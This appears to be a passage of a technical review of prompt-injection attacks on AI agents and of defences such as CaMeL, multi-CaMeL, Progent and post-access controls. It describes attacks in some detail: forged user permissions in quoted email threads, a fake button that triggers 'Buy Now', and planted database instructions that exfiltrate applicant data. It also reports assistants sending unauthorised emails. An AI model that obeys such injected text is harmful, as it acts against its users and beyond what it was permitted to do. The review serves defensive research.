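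One impossibility argument considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an approval is genuine and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, q, in both. It carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays 90% of the refund claims it can't verify will pay 90% of the false ones and refuse 10% of the true ones. Better reasoning can't lower the combined error rate, because the agent doesn't have the information to tell the two situations apart.

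The proof requires two such situations to exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't show that they always will. The agent might be able to check a digital signature, consult the company's records or ask the user. They reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent an unlimited number of new claims. That seems right for an agent that has to act alone on whatever it receives, but a refund assistant with access to the approvals database may never face the dilemma.

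The same proof applies to a human clerk who receives a forged letter. It is about deception in general, so it doesn't show that models will always obey planted commands.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested such tricks on an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the attacks and ran the assistant. In 150 scenarios, with up to three series of 15 attempts each, the attacker got the assistant to send an email 96.7% of the time, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user in the quoted thread below the email, and the assistant treated it as the user's permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

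An email program has a record of what the user sent, so a developer could probably block this trick by checking quoted messages against that record. The 96.7% figure therefore measures how easily an attacker can deceive an assistant that can't check quoted messages, a situation that is common but avoidable.

In another experiment, two of Meta's injection classifiers did little better or worse than chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed permission from nearly identical emails that didn't. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the classifiers received only the emails, without information about what the user had allowed, so they had no basis for identifying the false claims.

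False data can also make an agent misread its surroundings. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude's browser extension, which a user had asked to summarise customer reviews. The attacker's text imitated a "Read More" button but carried the identifier of the page's real "Buy Now" button. The agent tried to open the rest of a review and clicked "Buy Now" instead.

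### What training can promise

Training has lowered attack success rates a great deal, as the results for Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 show, but a low rate does not guarantee that an attack will fail. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison objects to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack to get through. The same objection applies to trained models, although a lower success rate still reduces the number of victims and makes attackers work harder.

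Training against injections can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that the user had asked only to read and summarise emails. When an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply 54.0% of the time. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied 88.2% of the time. Both models replied almost as often to emails without the false claim (49.8% and 85.1%). On injections from the LLMail-Inject competition, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign-70B warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

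### A task under CaMeL

Other defences set an agent's permitted actions before it reads any untrusted content. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it ended two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted content.

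Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's address is somewhere in the messages of a chat channel. CaMeL handles the task like this:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message. This model never sees the channel's messages.
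2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line of the program. It stores the messages and labels them untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address. The address keeps the untrusted label.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it applies a policy, which is a small function that allows or denies the action based on the tool, the values and their labels.

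Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the model to send them the company's files. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return an address. No line of the program sends files, so the attack fails however persuasive the message is. The possible sequences of actions depend only on the user's request and other trusted information, a property that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* So the claim that some injection will always work is false for attacks that need an action outside the plan.

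The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The program would run as planned and send the message to the wrong person. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would prevent this, but it would also block the user's task, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a looser policy that accepts an untrusted address but requires a trusted subject and body. The attacker could then receive only text that came from a trusted source, such as the time of the meeting. A company directory would solve the problem better, if outsiders can't edit it.

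Untrusted text can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the user asks the agent to cancel a booking if the hotel reports a problem, a false report will make the agent cancel it. The quarantined model can also produce a misleading summary, which harms a user who relies on it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner can't write the program in advance if the steps are in the untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests. AutoDojo's attacks worked best on requests like these. CaMeL avoids the risk by not doing such tasks, so users who need them will have to use a less strict system.

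CaMeL's policies also examine one action at a time. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs, so a developer can require, for example, someone's approval before the program isolates a computer. If a program breaks the rule, the system returns an explanation of how, and the privileged model writes a new program. The check helps control the order of actions but can't establish whether an address is really Bob's.

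### Several agents and the cost of control

Two agents that are each secure under CaMeL can be insecure when combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database, a second sent notifications, and a third, the orchestrator, gave them their tasks. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The orchestrator's program put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted, so the notification agent's planner added the extra email.

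Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted text has this weakness for at least one request. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving planner never sees the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed texts, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even with no defence, so multi-CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for it than these rates are.

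On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average. Tasks failed partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it. Developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results.

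Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI on three system-level defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. They left out CaMeL, another system-level defence, because rewording an injection can't add a line to a program that is already written. They took one successful injection from each of the 670 AgentDojo scenarios in which AutoPI had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B, and replayed it once, unchanged, with each defence in place. All three defences supported 351 of the scenarios.

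| Defence | Injections that worked again |
|---|---|
| Progent | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% |
| ROPE | 8.3% |

The defences lowered ordinary task completion by 18 to 32 percentage points, so an agent that normally finishes 80 tasks in 100 would finish between 48 and 62. The attack success rates are lower bounds, because AutoPI didn't adapt its attacks to the defences. AutoDojo does adapt its attacks, and its success rate against each of the three defences was also below 10%, so they seem to stop most current attacks. But they fall far short of CaMeL's guarantee and make the agent substantially less useful.

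### Assuming that the attacker gets in

Brodt and colleagues propose that developers should assume an injection will reach the model and should try to stop the attack at a later stage. The table lists the main controls that apply after initial access and how far anyone has tested them.

| Stage | Possible controls | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | Train the model to resist; give no tools to the model that reads outside text | Many tests of training, some adaptive; success rates fall but rarely to zero |
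| Reconnaissance | Keep private data and lists of tools away from the model that reads outside text | Little; AgentDojo and IPI Arena give the attacker a goal in advance |
| Persistence | Ask before saving to memory; treat saved notes as untrusted | Fixes to products after particular attacks, and small tests of planted rules |
| Command and control | Block unapproved web addresses; record tool calls | Little; Brodt and colleagues' review has only two such attacks |
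| Lateral movement | Send data between agents separately from instructions | Multi-CaMeL, against fixed attacks only |
| Action on objective | Limit tools; apply policies to each action; require a person's approval | The replay test, AutoDojo and Anthropic's browser test |

A developer who can't implement all of these controls should probably start by limiting the agent's final actions. Every attack in Brodt and colleagues' review includes an action on objective, but many skip persistence or lateral movement. For example, protecting an agent's memory would do nothing against the website containing instructions for agents to pay a false licence fee. The evidence for limiting actions is also better than the evidence for the other controls.

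David C likewise recommends ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the developer would let the stranger do. The rule is safe, but it makes the assistant less useful. If the stranger asks for a meeting, the assistant can't check the user's private calendar for a free time.

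Limits on an agent's actions work less well when an attack misuses an action the agent needs for its job. The developer of an agent that pays invoices can restrict payments to known suppliers and set a maximum amount. This reduces the possible loss but won't stop a false invoice that meets both conditions, and a person who approves each payment may miss it too.

Monitoring can help at several stages. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Successful teams in LLMail-Inject did fail many times on average before succeeding, but an attacker who practises on their own account can avoid this kind of detection.

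Brodt and colleagues want developers to combine these controls, but combinations are the least tested part of the proposal. If three controls each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all of them. In practice, similar controls often miss the same attacks, as the two skill auditors in Zhou's tests did. A text classifier and a spending limit are less likely to fail together, because wording that gets past the classifier doesn't change the limit. A red team would have to attack the whole chain over several sessions, with memory and other agents included, to measure how much such a combination helps.
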